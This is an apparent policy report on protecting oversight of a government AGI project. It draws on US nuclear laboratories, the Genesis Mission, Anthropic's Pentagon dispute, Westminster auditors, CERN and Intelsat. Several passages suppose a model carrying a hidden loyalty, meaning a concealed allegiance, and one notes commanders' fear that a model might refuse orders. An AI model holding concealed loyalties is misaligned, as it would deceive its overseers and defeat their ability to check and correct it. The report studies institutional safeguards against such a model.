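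Congress has given much firmer protection to scientific judgments about the nuclear stockpile. Every year the directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, assess whether the country's warheads are safe and reliable. By statute, the energy and defense secretaries must pass these reports to the president unchanged, and the president must forward them to Congress, though all three may add comments. Another provision forbids anyone, including the president's representatives, to punish a director for giving Congress a professional opinion on the stockpile.

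The directors cannot take a faulty warhead out of service, but a secretary who disagrees with them must present that disagreement alongside their own words. Congress could apply the same rule to laboratories that test AI models. It could also have those laboratories review each other's work, as Los Alamos and Livermore do with weapon designs, so that two groups of scientists would check for hidden loyalties.

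### Oppenheimer's clearance

By 1953 Oppenheimer had left Los Alamos and was directing the Institute for Advanced Study, a private research center in Princeton. He still advised the Atomic Energy Commission under a consulting contract. In 1949 he had chaired a committee that advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, which angered the bomb's supporters, including Lewis Strauss, who led the commission by 1953.

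In December 1953 President Eisenhower barred Oppenheimer from secret information while officials examined old and new allegations against him. Most concerned his ties to communist friends and relatives before and during the war, which Groves had known about when he cleared him. One concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. After a closed hearing the next spring, a three-member board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission also voted against restoring it, four to one, on June 29, 1954, the day before his consulting contract was due to expire.

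The Atomic Energy Commission could have let Oppenheimer's consulting contract lapse. Instead it ruled against him, which ended his influence on nuclear policy and warned other advisers, whatever the members' motives. In 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision after concluding that the process was unfair and had broken the commission's own rules.

Oppenheimer kept his job in Princeton, where the institute's trustees, who included Strauss, reappointed him as director that autumn. A private employer could therefore protect his salary and his freedom to do unclassified physics, but not his role in government. A weapons scientist at Los Alamos who lost his clearance would have been worse off, since almost every task there required one. The same would hold for staff at a secret AGI project, even if a university employed them.

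### How California lost sole control of Los Alamos

The University of California ran Los Alamos alone for 63 years. Its position weakened in 1999, when officials suspected a Los Alamos scientist, Wen Ho Lee, of passing nuclear secrets to China. Lee worked for the university, not the government, but this made little difference once Energy Secretary Bill Richardson wanted him gone. The university dismissed him in March under pressure from Richardson. Prosecutors later charged Lee with 59 offenses, none of them espionage, and dropped all but one in return for a guilty plea. The judge apologized to him for the nine months he had spent in jail awaiting trial.

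Other failures followed. Computer drives holding weapons data went missing in 2000, and investigators looked into the misuse of laboratory purchase cards in 2002. In April 2003 Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham announced that the university would have to compete for the contract when it expired. Congress then passed a law requiring competition for Los Alamos and four other laboratories whose contracts were more than 50 years old.

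In December 2005 the department chose a new company, Los Alamos National Security, in which the university shared control with the engineering firm Bechtel and two other businesses. The university had earned about $8 million a year from the laboratory. The new company could earn nearly ten times as much, depending on its performance.

The larger fee gave the department more leverage over the company. In February 2014 a drum of radioactive waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository because workers had packed it with an unsuitable absorbent. The department paid the company about $6 million of a possible $63 million for that year, and later decided to replace the company. The University of California, Battelle and the Texas A&M University System have run the laboratory since 2018.

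The department had documented reasons for these decisions, so they do not show that it punishes contractors for scientific dissent. But the department could replace the managers without rebuilding the project, because a change of contractor disrupts the work very little. In 2006 and again in 2018, the laboratory stayed open and most of the staff moved to the new employer.

### Two commissions on micromanagement

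In 1995 a task force led by Robert Galvin, a former head of Motorola, told the energy secretary that detailed instructions from Congress and the department had made the laboratories inefficient, with managers at every level spending their time on compliance instead of research. The task force wanted to move the laboratories out of the department and into a nonprofit corporation with its own trustees. After *Lebron* and *Slaughter*, this move could bring the laboratories back under the president's control if officials chose most of the trustees.

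Congress set up another commission almost 20 years later. The commission reported in 2015 that more than 50 earlier studies over four decades had found much the same problems, and that trust between the department and many of the laboratories had broken down. It thought the department should tell the laboratories what to achieve and let them decide how. Instead, officials divided budgets into small sums with separate conditions and checked individual transactions.

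Both groups were mainly concerned with purchasing, safety rules, construction and paperwork. Neither found that officials routinely dictated the results of experiments. But a laboratory with honest scientists can still need permission to buy a computer, and at an AGI project that purchase might matter as much as the science. The department also had a case for close supervision, because Los Alamos had lost track of secrets and mishandled waste that the public paid to clean up.

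### Dismissals, budgets and contracts since 2025

The laboratories' private status protected their employees in February 2025, when the Trump administration dismissed federal workers who were still on probation. The administration dismissed hundreds at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that oversees the weapons laboratories, but reversed most of those dismissals within days. The order did not apply to the scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia because they were not federal workers.

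Federal funding decisions still affected contractor staff. In May 2025 the National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Colorado laid off 114 people, citing stop-work orders, new federal directives and budget changes. That December the Department of Energy renamed it the National Laboratory of the Rockies, which fit the administration's preference for other forms of energy. The same contractor continued to run the laboratory, but the department wanted less renewable energy research from it.

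Congress can limit such cuts, but it has to do so each year when it votes on funding. For 2026 the administration asked for $7.1 billion, about 14 percent less than the year before, for the department's Office of Science, which funds ten of the laboratories. Congress provided about $8.4 billion.

In January 2025 a new contractor took over Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, after the Department of Energy opened the contract to competition under President Biden. The University of Chicago and a research association ran the previous contractor, and both belong to the new one, along with two companies.

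An order of April 30, 2026 could change the laboratories' contracts. It made fixed prices the default in federal contracting, and the law firm Covington notes that each agency had 90 days to seek changes to its ten largest contracts without fixed prices. Laboratory contracts repay the operator's costs and are among the Energy Department's largest. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026) lists exceptions for emergencies and for research on major systems, which do not obviously cover basic science. A fixed price works badly for research whose cost nobody can predict. A laboratory that had to promise particular results for a set sum would have a reason to avoid awkward questions that might delay delivery.

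### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the closest thing the United States has to a national AI project in contractor-run laboratories. President Trump launched it by executive order on November 24, 2025, comparing its ambition to that of the Manhattan Project. It is meant to train AI models on the government's scientific data and build AI agents that test hypotheses and run experiments. It focuses on science rather than AGI, but a later AGI project could use the same computers, staff and contracts.

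The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) puts the energy secretary in charge of carrying out the program and setting priorities within the department. The secretary may have a senior political appointee run it day to day. The president's science adviser provides general leadership and guidance to participating agencies. The secretary also writes the rules on who may use the platform, who owns the resulting inventions, and how outside partners handle data and models.

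Laboratory directors have no vote in this structure. The order treats their laboratories as resources for a common platform. The secretary must report progress to the president each year, through the science adviser and the budget director, but the order requires no report to Congress. It does not suspend the laboratories' contracts, so scientists keep their private employers, but the political appointees choose the research problems.

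The Genesis Mission progressed quickly in its first year for a federal science program. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) reports 297 research projects at 369 institutions, with 20 federal agencies taking part. The list of scientific challenges has grown from 26 to 33. Idaho National Laboratory leads a nuclear power project with 32 partners, and Brookhaven leads one that simulates the electric grid. The department also brought the Lux supercomputer into service in less than a year. These figures measure activity, and it is too early to judge whether the mission will meet its goal of doubling the productivity of American science within a decade.

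Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the Genesis Mission, had spent months asking Congress for more money, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. In July the administration pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed research, but its senior science official acknowledged that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, according to Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting other research money to the mission, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. Whether or not he is right, a laboratory whose other programs are shrinking has a strong reason to propose work that fits the mission.

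The department also depends on companies. Partners in the mission's consortium have promised AI tools and computing worth $2.5 billion, far more than the $293 million the department offered researchers in March 2026. Companies that own their models can attach conditions to their use, unlike a laboratory operator working with government property.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic tried to enforce conditions of that kind. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025. In talks over how the military could use its Claude models, the company wanted assurances that they would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the department wanted to use them for every lawful purpose. The talks failed, and in early 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the military's use of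 Claude and barred defense contractors from using it in their Pentagon work.

The department relied on two legal grounds, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation, finding no meaningful threat to national security and calling the measure unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had enough grounds to treat Claude's continued use in its systems as a security risk under the law (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic was considering a further appeal.

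The department has a serious argument. An unelected supplier that can veto military uses has power over policy, and commanders may fear that a model will refuse an order at a bad moment. Congress, not a company's terms of use, should set limits on surveillance and weapons. Anthropic could answer that Congress had not set the limits the company wanted, and that a seller may decline to sell. None of this explains why the company should also lose its sales to other contractors over a disagreement about terms.

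Anthropic's position was much stronger than a laboratory operator's. It owned its models, had other customers and could afford to sue. The government could neither order its directors to leave nor take Claude's weights, at least without emergency powers. Even so, its refusal did not stop the military from using AI for the purposes in dispute. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Defense Department within hours of the break with Anthropic, and a contractor's refusal has less effect when a rival can do the work.

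### What contractors may tell Congress

On November 20, 2026, less than three weeks after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trump signed an order on what contractors may disclose to lawmakers. It covers all federal contractors and their subcontractors, and therefore the operators of the national laboratories. Contractors must immediately tell the White House and their contracting agency about any request from Congress about their work for the executive branch or their communications with it. They must also withhold communications that the administration considers protected by executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep some internal advice confidential.

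A contractor that disobeys the order could lose its contract or its eligibility for new ones, according to ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to coordinate with White House on congressional inquiries* (2026). The White House argued that agencies cannot share sensitive information with contractors if Congress can get it from them. The concern has some merit, because an agency should not lose a valid privilege just because it hired a company to do the work. But under the order the administration decides what is privileged, and a contractor that disagrees risks losing federal work.

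In a similar dispute in the 1970s, a House subcommittee demanded letters in which the FBI had asked AT&T for help with wiretaps. AT&T was willing to comply, so the Justice Department had to sue to stop it. The D.C. Circuit refused to give either Congress or the executive branch complete control and told them to negotiate, then in 1977 set out a procedure that gave congressional staff limited access. Under the new order, the White House could keep a contractor silent without first persuading a judge.

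Congress can respond with a subpoena. Tillipman (2026) argues in *Trump's new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress' oversight authority* that contractors must now choose between risking their business today and risking contempt proceedings later. The risk to their business is greater for now because the Justice Department, which normally decides whether to prosecute contempt of Congress, answers to the president who issued the order. A later administration might decide differently, and either house could ask a court to enforce its subpoena. The order itself may also face a legal challenge, according to Inquisitr's *Trump orders contractors to notify White House before responding to Congress* (2026).

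Because an executive order cannot repeal a statute, the weapons laboratory directors should still be able to give Congress their professional opinion of the stockpile. Another law forbids contractors to punish employees who tell a member of Congress about lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a serious danger to public safety. This law has gaps that would matter for AI. It does not apply to the intelligence agencies, and it does not protect the contractor itself from the government. A scientist who reported a hidden loyalty in an AI system might keep their job, but the laboratory could still lose its contract.

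The order would do the most damage where contractors might otherwise be useful, with a private laboratory testing the government's models and reporting to Congress. The White House would learn of each request before Congress got an answer and could try to withhold the laboratory's communications with its agency. It might claim that the order also covers requests from the GAO, because the GAO works for Congress, although federal contracts commonly give the Comptroller General a right to inspect a contractor's records. If Congress hired the laboratory itself, through the GAO or another legislative agency, that work would fall outside the order's stated subject, work for the executive branch, but a laboratory with other federal contracts would still have those to lose.

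### Whether private staff can refuse

Unlike soldiers, private employees can refuse an order and resign without the government's permission. In 1945 about 70 scientists at the University of Chicago's wartime laboratory signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard asking Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan unless Japan had rejected publicly announced terms. They kept their jobs, but the petition went through Groves's office and did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima. By then the army had the weapon and did not need the scientists' consent to use it.

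Refusal works better earlier, while the customer still needs the staff. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, but the Pentagon continued with other companies. The employees had real freedom to change what their employer did, though this did not give them control over the government.

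Scarce knowledge is the strongest protection that staff at a national laboratory have. The department kept nearly the whole workforce each time it changed the operator of Los Alamos, because no other group could have looked after the weapons designed there. It could easily replace a director who resigned in protest, but not several hundred specialists who all refused at once. This protection weakens as an AGI project succeeds. If AI systems can do most of the research, the department will need fewer of the people who might refuse, and a contractor with a small staff and no rights in the model will have little to withhold.

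## How do parliamentary democracies protect auditors from ministers?

In the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, a state auditor checks the government's accounts, examines how well its programs work and reports to parliament. These auditors do much the same job as the US Comptroller General. Each serves a single long term, and ministers cannot dismiss them without a vote in parliament.

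That vote protects an auditor less than it might seem. American voters elect the president and Congress separately, so the two are often rivals. In a parliamentary system, the prime minister holds office because a majority of the elected house supports the government. That majority can usually pass the government's budget, fill most committee seats and rewrite the law on audit. An auditor who answers to parliament may therefore answer, in practice, to the ministers' own party. New Zealand ranked only 18th in the world for budget oversight in one international survey, partly because Westminster systems do not sharply separate the executive from the legislature, according to Transparency International New Zealand's *New Zealand Open Budget Survey results show the need for continuous improvement*.

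In 1997, after several critical audit reports, Premier Jeff Kennett's government in the Australian state of Victoria used its majority in both houses to pass a law that moved most of the auditor-general's staff to a separate agency, which had to compete with private firms for audit work. Kennett lost office two years later, after three independent members who held the balance of power made restoring the auditor's position one of their demands. The next government reversed the change and, in 2003, wrote the office's protection into the state constitution so that a later majority could not weaken it without a referendum.

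Few parliaments have gone that far. Most protect their auditors by giving the opposition, or every party, a share in decisions that the majority could otherwise make alone.

### What makes someone an officer of parliament

An officer of parliament holds a post created by statute and works independently on parliament's behalf. Lesley Ferguson, an official of New Zealand's parliament, explains that the governor-general, who represents the monarch, appoints that country's officers on the recommendation of the House of Representatives. The three officers are the auditor-general, an environment commissioner and the ombudsman, who handles complaints about officials (McGee, *Ombudsmen and officers of Parliament*).

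New Zealand has unusually clear rules for creating such a post. Beattie (2006), in *Officers of Parliament*, lists five criteria that a parliamentary committee set in 1989:

1. The officer must exist only to check the arbitrary use of power by the executive.
2. The officer may do only work that the House itself could do if it wished.
3. Parliament should create such officers rarely.
4. The House should review from time to time whether each post still deserves the status.
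5. Each post should have its own statute.

The second criterion leads to much the same limit as *Buckley* and *Bowsher* in the United States. An inspector of a state AGI project would easily meet the criterion, but someone who guarded the model weights might not, because that is ordinary government work. Unlike the American limit, New Zealand's is a policy, which a later parliament could drop without asking a court.

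A special committee, chaired by the Speaker and open to every party in parliament, is responsible for the three officers. It runs the search for each new officer, and Beattie reports that it is meant to choose a candidate unanimously. It also settles the officers' budgets before the government presents its spending plans. The finance minister takes part, but the committee makes the recommendation.

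The committee can also act against an officer. Martin Matthews became auditor-general in February 2017. The committee then commissioned an inquiry into how he had handled an employee's fraud in his previous job as head of the transport ministry, and he resigned that August without the House ever voting on his removal.

### Four state auditors compared

| | United Kingdom | Canada | Australia | New Zealand |
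|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a candidate | Prime minister | Cabinet, after consulting party leaders | Prime minister | Committee open to all parties |
| Who must agree | Chair of the public accounts committee, then the Commons | Both houses | Public accounts committee of both houses | The House |
| Term | 10 years, once | 10 years, once | 10 years, once | Up to 7 years, once |
| Removal | If both houses ask; no listed grounds | For cause, if both houses ask | For misbehavior or incapacity, if both houses ask | For disability, bankruptcy, neglect of duty or misconduct, if the House asks |
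| Budget | A commission of MPs reviews it; the Commons votes | Government proposes; parliament votes | Committee advises; government proposes; parliament votes | Committee recommends; the House votes |
| What the auditor may inspect | Accounts and value for money, but not the merits of policy | Accounts and management of programs; cabinet papers are disputed | Documents, witnesses and premises; the Attorney-General can keep findings secret | Nearly all public bodies, with power to demand documents and testimony |

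In Britain, the opposition can veto the government's choice of chief auditor. Under the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011, the monarch appoints the Comptroller and Auditor General, who leads the National Audit Office, after the House of Commons passes a motion requesting the appointment. Only the prime minister may propose the motion, and only with the agreement of the chair of the Committee of Public Accounts, who by convention belongs to the opposition. Neither side can therefore install an ally alone, even if the prime minister has a large majority.

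The American commission for choosing a Comptroller General has no such veto, so the White House could bypass it in November 2026. Britain made routine use of its rule that July, when the Commons approved a new chair for the National Audit Office's board, a post filled by the same procedure. Westminster Brief's *National Audit Office* reports that the head of the public accounts committee had also led the selection panel for that appointment.

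The rule still has weak points. The act does not require the chair to come from the opposition. Since 2010 the whole House has elected the chair by secret ballot, so government members can help choose which opposition member holds the veto. Parliament could also repeal the act by simple majority, because Britain has no entrenched constitution.

Australia's committee must also approve a candidate, but its current chair, Josh Burns, belongs to the governing Labor Party, so the committee's approval is a less certain check than approval by an opposition member.

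Before 2011, a British auditor could serve indefinitely. Parallel Parliament's *Appointment of the Chair of the National Audit Office* (2011) records the change to a fixed ten-year term. Sir John Bourn had held the post for two decades and left in 2008 after criticism of his travel expenses. A single fixed term prevents an auditor from becoming entrenched in this way, and an auditor who cannot serve again has no reason to please whoever decides on reappointments.

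### Scoring independence

The International Organization of Supreme Audit Institutions, a worldwide association of state auditors, has set out eight principles of independence. They cover the legal framework, secure tenure, a broad mandate, access to information, the duty to report, control over what to publish, follow-up of recommendations, and money and staff.

*Independence of the Australasian Auditors General Report 2025* (Young, Nethery and colleagues, 2025) turns these principles into an index of 60 features of audit law, each scored from 0 to 7 according to who decides the matter. A feature scores 0 if the executive decides or the law is silent, 4 if parliament decides, 6 if the auditor-general decides and 7 if the law itself settles the matter. The highest possible total is 381.

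| Jurisdiction | Score in 2025 | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Capital Territory | 343 | 90% |
| Queensland | 343 | 90% |
| New Zealand | 314 | 82% |
| Fiji | 293 | 77% |
| Australia (federal) | 267 | 70% |
| Northern Territory | 192 | 50% |

Seven of the 12 jurisdictions in the study scored above 80 percent. The weakest area overall was money and staffing. Federal Australia scored only 53 percent on freedom to decide what to publish, compared with a median of 78 percent.

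The index measures statutes, not behavior. Fiji passed a new audit law in 2025 and now outscores Australia, though the law has had little time to face a hostile government. Young and colleagues themselves warn of this limitation, having found that numerous governments withheld sensitive information from auditors whose statutes gave them unqualified access. Those governments argued that older conventions of secrecy overrode the statutes. Young and colleagues recommend that audit laws expressly name cabinet papers and legal advice, as New South Wales does. A council of the auditors-general, which naturally favors more autonomy for its members, sponsored the study.

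The OECD's *Safeguarding the independence of supreme audit institutions* likewise concludes that independence depends on professional norms, credibility and working relationships as well as on law. No index measures those three non-legal factors well, so disputes between auditors and governments are better evidence than index scores of whether the protections work.

### Australia's budget dispute

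Australia's auditor-general has secure tenure but not a secure budget. The Australian National Audit Office lost an average of about A$5 million a year over five years, according to the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit's *Budget Day Statement* (2026). One cause is the "efficiency dividend", an automatic yearly cut that applies to most federal agencies. Without it, the office's basic funding would be A$10.3 million a year higher.

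In May 2026 the committee backed the Australian National Audit Office's request for another A$10.5 million a year. But the committee can only recommend. Ministers write the budget, so they can reduce the number of audits without objecting to any particular one. In July the office was still planning only 38 to 42 performance audits for the year, against the 48 that parliament expects, according to the *ANAO Corporate Plan 2026–27*.

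The government has a fair argument for treating the office like other agencies. Every agency can name good work it would do with more money, and an exemption for auditors would invite others to ask for one. The office also asked to keep the fees it charges some public bodies, but even the committee hesitated over this because members feared the office might then raise its charges or favor audits that bring in revenue. A charge on AI developers to fund their inspection would carry the same risk.

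### Secrets that auditors could see but not publish

Defense is the closest parallel to a secret AGI project. During the 1970s, British governments of both parties hid Chevaline, an upgrade to the country's nuclear missiles that cost about £1 billion, from Parliament. A minister disclosed it in 1980. The public accounts committee complained in 1982 that nobody had told Parliament the cost, and the defense ministry then agreed to report every year on its largest projects. Those reports, later published by the National Audit Office, continued until 2015.

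Australia began a similar report in 2008. The Department of Defence supplied figures on cost, schedule and performance, and the audit office reviewed them. From 2021–22 the department barred publication of some figures on security grounds. At first this affected four projects, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Defence Major Projects Report at an end*. In the last edition it affected 19 of 21 projects, and the 21 were worth A$81.5 billion in total.

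The auditors still saw everything, but they could no longer tell the public when equipment was due and how late it was. In December 2025 Auditor-General Caralee McLiesh advised the parliamentary committee that the report no longer served its purpose, and in March 2026 the committee stopped asking for it. The Senate asked McLiesh to bring it back.

McLiesh declined in a letter in the Australian National Audit Office's *Resolution of the Senate requesting the ANAO reinstate the Defence MPR* (2026). She pointed out that only the committee could commission the report and that reviving it would leave fewer staff for other audits. She preferred performance audits, in which she chooses the scope, tests the evidence more thoroughly and decides what to disclose. Critics were not persuaded, and Strategic Analysis Australia's *The tragic death of the Major Projects Report* blamed the department and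 governments of both major parties for a long campaign against openness.

McLiesh's approach gives her more, but not complete, control. Australian law lets the Attorney-General order the auditor to keep information out of a public report. An Attorney-General first used that power in 2018, to remove passages from an audit of the army's purchase of armored vehicles from Thales. A minister responsible for an AGI project could justify secrecy much more easily than one buying armored vehicles.

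Britain gives the auditors of its intelligence agencies partial protection from ministers. The National Audit Office audits the agencies' accounts, and the government shows them to the chair of the public accounts committee, an opposition politician, but does not publish them. An inspector who found a hidden loyalty in a classified model could likewise report it to an opposition politician with a security clearance. That politician could not tell voters, but could question ministers in private and would know whether their answers were true.

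### An empty post in Canada

Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer estimates the cost of government plans and election promises. The officer is not an auditor, but this work is similarly awkward for ministers. Both houses must approve each appointment, but the cabinet can name an interim officer for up to six months without their approval.

Yves Giroux's seven-year term as Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer ended in September 2025 without a successor, although the end date was known from the start. Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed Jason Jacques, a senior member of the office, for six months (Global News, 2025). The government began taking applications for the permanent post only in November (BNN Bloomberg, *The clock is ticking for Ottawa to appoint a new parliamentary budget*, 2026).

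Jacques's term ran out on March 2, 2026, and nobody replaced him. The staff could finish existing work without an officer but could not publish reports or accept new requests from members of parliament, according to Medicine Hat News' *There's no PBO* (2026). Later that month a Commons committee recommended Jacques for a full term (Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates, *Appointment of the Parliamentary Budget Officer*, 2026). The government instead nominated Annette Ryan, an experienced federal official, and sent her name to both houses. Lewis (2026), in *A New Parliamentary Budget Officer and a Chance for Renewal*, welcomed the nomination but asked why it had taken so long.

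Jacques had been blunt about the state of federal finances, so opposition members suspected that the delay was deliberate, though slow administration would explain it equally well. Either way, the law let the government silence the office by leaving the post vacant. The GAO avoids this problem because one of its own staff takes over automatically when its top post is empty.

A temporary post also weakens an officer who wants the job permanently. For six months, Jacques commented on the cabinet's budget while needing its favor to keep his job.

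### What an auditor cannot do

Like the GAO, these offices cannot order a minister to stop a program. If a department ignores a finding, the auditor depends on members of parliament to call witnesses, withhold money or change the law.

Canada's Supreme Court applied this logic even to an auditor's access to documents. In the 1980s Auditor General Kenneth Dye asked for cabinet papers on the purchase of an oil company by the state-owned Petro-Canada. Ministers refused, and Dye sued. The Court ruled in 1989 that he could not use the courts to get the papers, because the statute gave him another remedy, to report the refusal to the House of Commons. The governing party then had a majority in the House. The GAO's suit against Vice President Cheney also failed, though on different grounds.

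Follow-up is often poor too. A plan by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada set a date as late as 2026–27 for its first annual report on whether departments had carried out its past recommendations.

The British auditor also has an old, separate duty, reflected in the title "Comptroller", to authorize each release of money from the government's main account. The auditor checks only that Parliament has approved the spending, and may not refuse because a project is unwise. New Zealand's auditor has a similar duty and can stop unlawful payments. These powers are a useful precedent for guarding an AI model. An officer of parliament could hold one of the keys needed to run the model, and use it whenever the conditions in the statute were met. *Bowsher* would make this risky in the United States if the officer had to interpret those conditions, but a Westminster parliament faces no such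 barrier.

### What publicity has achieved

Defenders of these offices reply that a public finding can achieve the same result as an order. The National Audit Office claims in its *NAO Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) that its work in 2025 saved money and improved services, but such claims rest partly on the office's own estimates and are harder to check than individual cases.

In 1991 British ministers decided to spend £234 million of aid on a hydroelectric dam at Pergau in Malaysia, a country to which Britain was also selling arms. Sir Tim Lankester, the senior official responsible for the aid budget, thought the dam was a waste of money. Under British rules, an official in his position is personally answerable to Parliament for spending, and one who objects must ask the minister for a written instruction before going ahead. Lankester did so. The National Audit Office reported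 on this in 1993, the public accounts committee questioned Lankester, and a campaign group took the government to court. In 1994 the High Court ruled the aid unlawful.

After the ruling, the government paid for the rest of the dam from another fund. But the ruling did change how Britain gave aid, and in 2002 Parliament passed a law that tied most aid to reducing poverty. The auditor never had power over the decision, but could show that a minister had overruled an expert, and when. Officials at an AGI project could have the same duty to demand a written instruction before, for example, changing whom a model obeys. The auditor would get a copy at once.

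In February 2004 Canada's Auditor General, Sheila Fraser, reported on a C$250 million program that paid advertising firms to promote the federal government in Quebec. More than C$100 million of that had gone to the firms in fees and commissions, and officials had broken the rules repeatedly. Prime Minister Paul Martin, who had already canceled the program, set up a public inquiry. His party lost its majority that June. The other parties brought the government down in November 2005, soon after the inquiry's first report, and it lost the election that followed. The next government's reforms created the post of Parliamentary Budget Officer.

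A parliament can remove a prime minister faster than Congress can remove a president. It can do so in a day with a simple majority of the elected house, while removing a president takes two-thirds of the Senate. An auditor's report can therefore bring down a government if it leads just enough of the government's own supporters to change sides. But Martin by then led a minority government, and a prime minister with a large and loyal majority could have survived the same report.

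### Auditors and government AI

Audit offices have begun to examine how governments use AI. In May 2026 Ontario's auditor general found that the province's AI strategy still lacked key components and that thousands of civil servants were using unsafe AI websites. The audit also found inaccuracies in AI tools that take notes for doctors, CP24 (2026) reported. The year before, Canada's federal auditor tested the tax agency's chatbot, which answered two of six questions correctly, according to a committee hearing exchange on openparliament.ca. In Australia, auditors found that more than a third of federal bodies had no internal AI policy although AI use had greatly increased, according to the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit.

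The National Audit Office's *The NAO's AI Strategy* (2026) promises independent checks on AI across the British public sector. Like the other audits, these checks concern value for money, safe use and openness. None of this work is close to searching a frontier model for a hidden loyalty, which would take a great deal of computing power and specialists whom AI companies pay far more than any audit office can. An office that cannot afford 48 ordinary audits a year would need new money for such a search.

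Parliament could give an inspector of an AGI project most of the protections that the four state auditors have, and correct the faults that these disputes exposed. The inspector would serve a single ten-year term, and an opposition member named in the statute would have to agree to the appointment. A deputy would take over automatically during a vacancy. An all-party committee would set the budget, and the government would have to include that amount in its spending bill.

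The inspector's staff would work inside the project, with their own copies of its models and training records. Someone other than a minister, such as a panel of judges, could decide on their security clearances. The inspector would also need to test each model before the government used it. Lankester's objection reached the public two years after ministers had approved the dam, and a model with a hidden loyalty could do its damage in far less time.

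## Can a treaty organization keep a project out of any one government's hands?

Governments that want to share control of a project can set up an intergovernmental organization, a body that exists under a treaty and answers to its member states. A parliament cannot rewrite that treaty on its own, although it can repeal the statute that protects its auditor. Usually no president or prime minister can choose the organization's head alone, and none may give orders to its staff.

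A treaty organization depends on its members, which can stop paying, leave, or send police into a building on their own territory. In 2002 the United States led a campaign that removed the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. In 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court and announced that it was leaving dozens of other bodies. A treaty can make a takeover by one government slower and more visible, but whether it can prevent one depends largely on where the project keeps its computers and who supplies them.

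### What a treaty creates

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has the usual features of a treaty organization. Its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives it legal personality, so it can own property, sign contracts and employ people in its own name. A council of member states sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the Director-General. The Director-General and staff may not "seek or receive instructions" from any government, and members promise not to try to influence them. CERN (2017) lists further protections, including immunity from national courts, premises that the authorities may not enter without consent, and the power to write its own staff and safety rules.

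The president cannot dismiss the head of a treaty organization, who is not an officer of the United States. But the president instructs the American delegate to the organization's council and can replace one who disobeys, so in practice the president controls the United States' share of the votes.

The organization also could not police American companies on its own. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit refused to treat later decisions by the members of an ozone treaty as law enforceable in American courts, partly because it doubted that Congress could give lawmaking power to an international body. If the members of an AGI treaty agreed to stop rival developers, a federal agency under the president's control would have to enforce the ban in the United States.

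### CERN: one state, one vote

Members pay CERN in proportion to national income, but each has one vote. Germany pays about a fifth of the budget. Dismissing the Director-General requires the votes of two-thirds of all member states under the convention. CERN had 25 members in 2025, so Germany would have needed 16 others on its side. Any nine states could have blocked the dismissal by voting no, abstaining or staying away.

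The budget needs the approval of only two-thirds of the members present and voting. A member loses its vote if it owes more than its contributions for the current and previous years combined, so a large contributor cannot withhold money indefinitely and still vote.

CERN is not allowed to do military work and must publish its results or otherwise make them available. A government would therefore gain little by seizing it, because it has no secrets or weapons. An AGI project could not safely publish its model weights if they were dangerous. CERN's peaceful record is therefore weak evidence that governments would respect the independence of a laboratory whose product could decide a war.

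### Intelsat: votes by share

Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites, had more commercial and strategic value. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and the philosopher Will MacAskill, describes how it began. The US government wanted a victory in the space race and influence in developing countries, and did not want AT&T to own the system. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to work with other countries. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed an interim agreement.

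Each member had votes equal to its financial share, which depended on expected use. The treaty text in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists shares of 61 percent for the United States, 8.4 for Britain, 6.1 each for France and West Germany, 3.75 for Canada, 2.75 for Australia and 2 for Japan. Forethought puts the American share at 60.1 percent.

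The United States could decide routine questions alone. For 14 kinds of important decision, the votes in favor had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5. Choosing the type of satellite was one of these:

1. The United States started with 61 votes and needed 73.5.
2. Canada, Australia and Japan could bring it to 69.5, so it also needed some European support.
3. If the governing committee could not agree within 60 days, the required margin for the main global system fell to 8.5. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 between them.
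4. The other members could not choose a satellite without the United States, because together they had only 39 votes.

New members could together hold at most 17 percent, which kept the American share just above half. COMSAT, which cast the American votes, also ran the system day to day. According to Forethought, the members made most decisions unanimously, but they all knew what would happen if they disagreed.

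The United States accepted this generous start on the understanding that the members would negotiate again. Under INTELSAT's permanent treaty (1971), which took effect in 1973, no governor on the board could cast more than 40 percent of the votes. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, regardless of their share of the votes. On a board of 20, the United States could therefore block a proposal only if three other governors also refused to support it.

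| | CERN | Intelsat from 1964 | Intelsat from 1973 |
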